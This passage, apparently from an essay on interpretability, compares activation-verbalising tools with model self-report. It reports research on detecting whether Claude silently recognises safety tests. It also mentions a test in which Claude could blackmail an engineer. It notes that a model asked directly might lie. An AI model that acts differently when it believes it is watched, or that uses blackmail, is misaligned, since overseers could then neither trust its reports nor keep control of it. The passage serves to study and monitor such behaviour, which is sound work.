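| Natural language autoencoder | A trained copy | One activation |

SelfIE comes closest to self-report because the model that produced the activations also describes them, without further training. But researchers still choose which activations it describes, and it writes the description in a separate run whose input doesn't include the conversation.

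Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this restriction can be an advantage. They wanted to know whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so. If they asked Claude afterwards, it might reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed while answering, or it might lie. They suggest that a verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. They also suggest that it may report honestly even if the target model would not, because its reward depends on encoding the activation fully.

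On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that it knew it was being tested in 26 per cent of problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can observe what Claude believed, but the rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Claude might have given the same information if they had asked. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, mentions of being tested were more common in its responses than in the descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

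The explainer doesn't have to be a copy of the target. As critics of Belinda Li's experiments pointed out, a copy has the advantage of sharing the target's number format, but training can apparently make up for not having it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that an explainer based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters described larger models' activations better than explainers built from those models did. If a smaller, unrelated model can describe the activations better, the descriptions don't depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. The paper's training method also made explainers invent patients' names far less often when they described activations from clinical summaries.

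Tools that turn activations into sentences are a form of inspection, but they share the main weakness of self-report. Activation patching produces a measured change in the output, whereas these tools produce a sentence from a language model, which may add claims because they sound plausible. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about an AI's "true thoughts" will treat such sentences as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.
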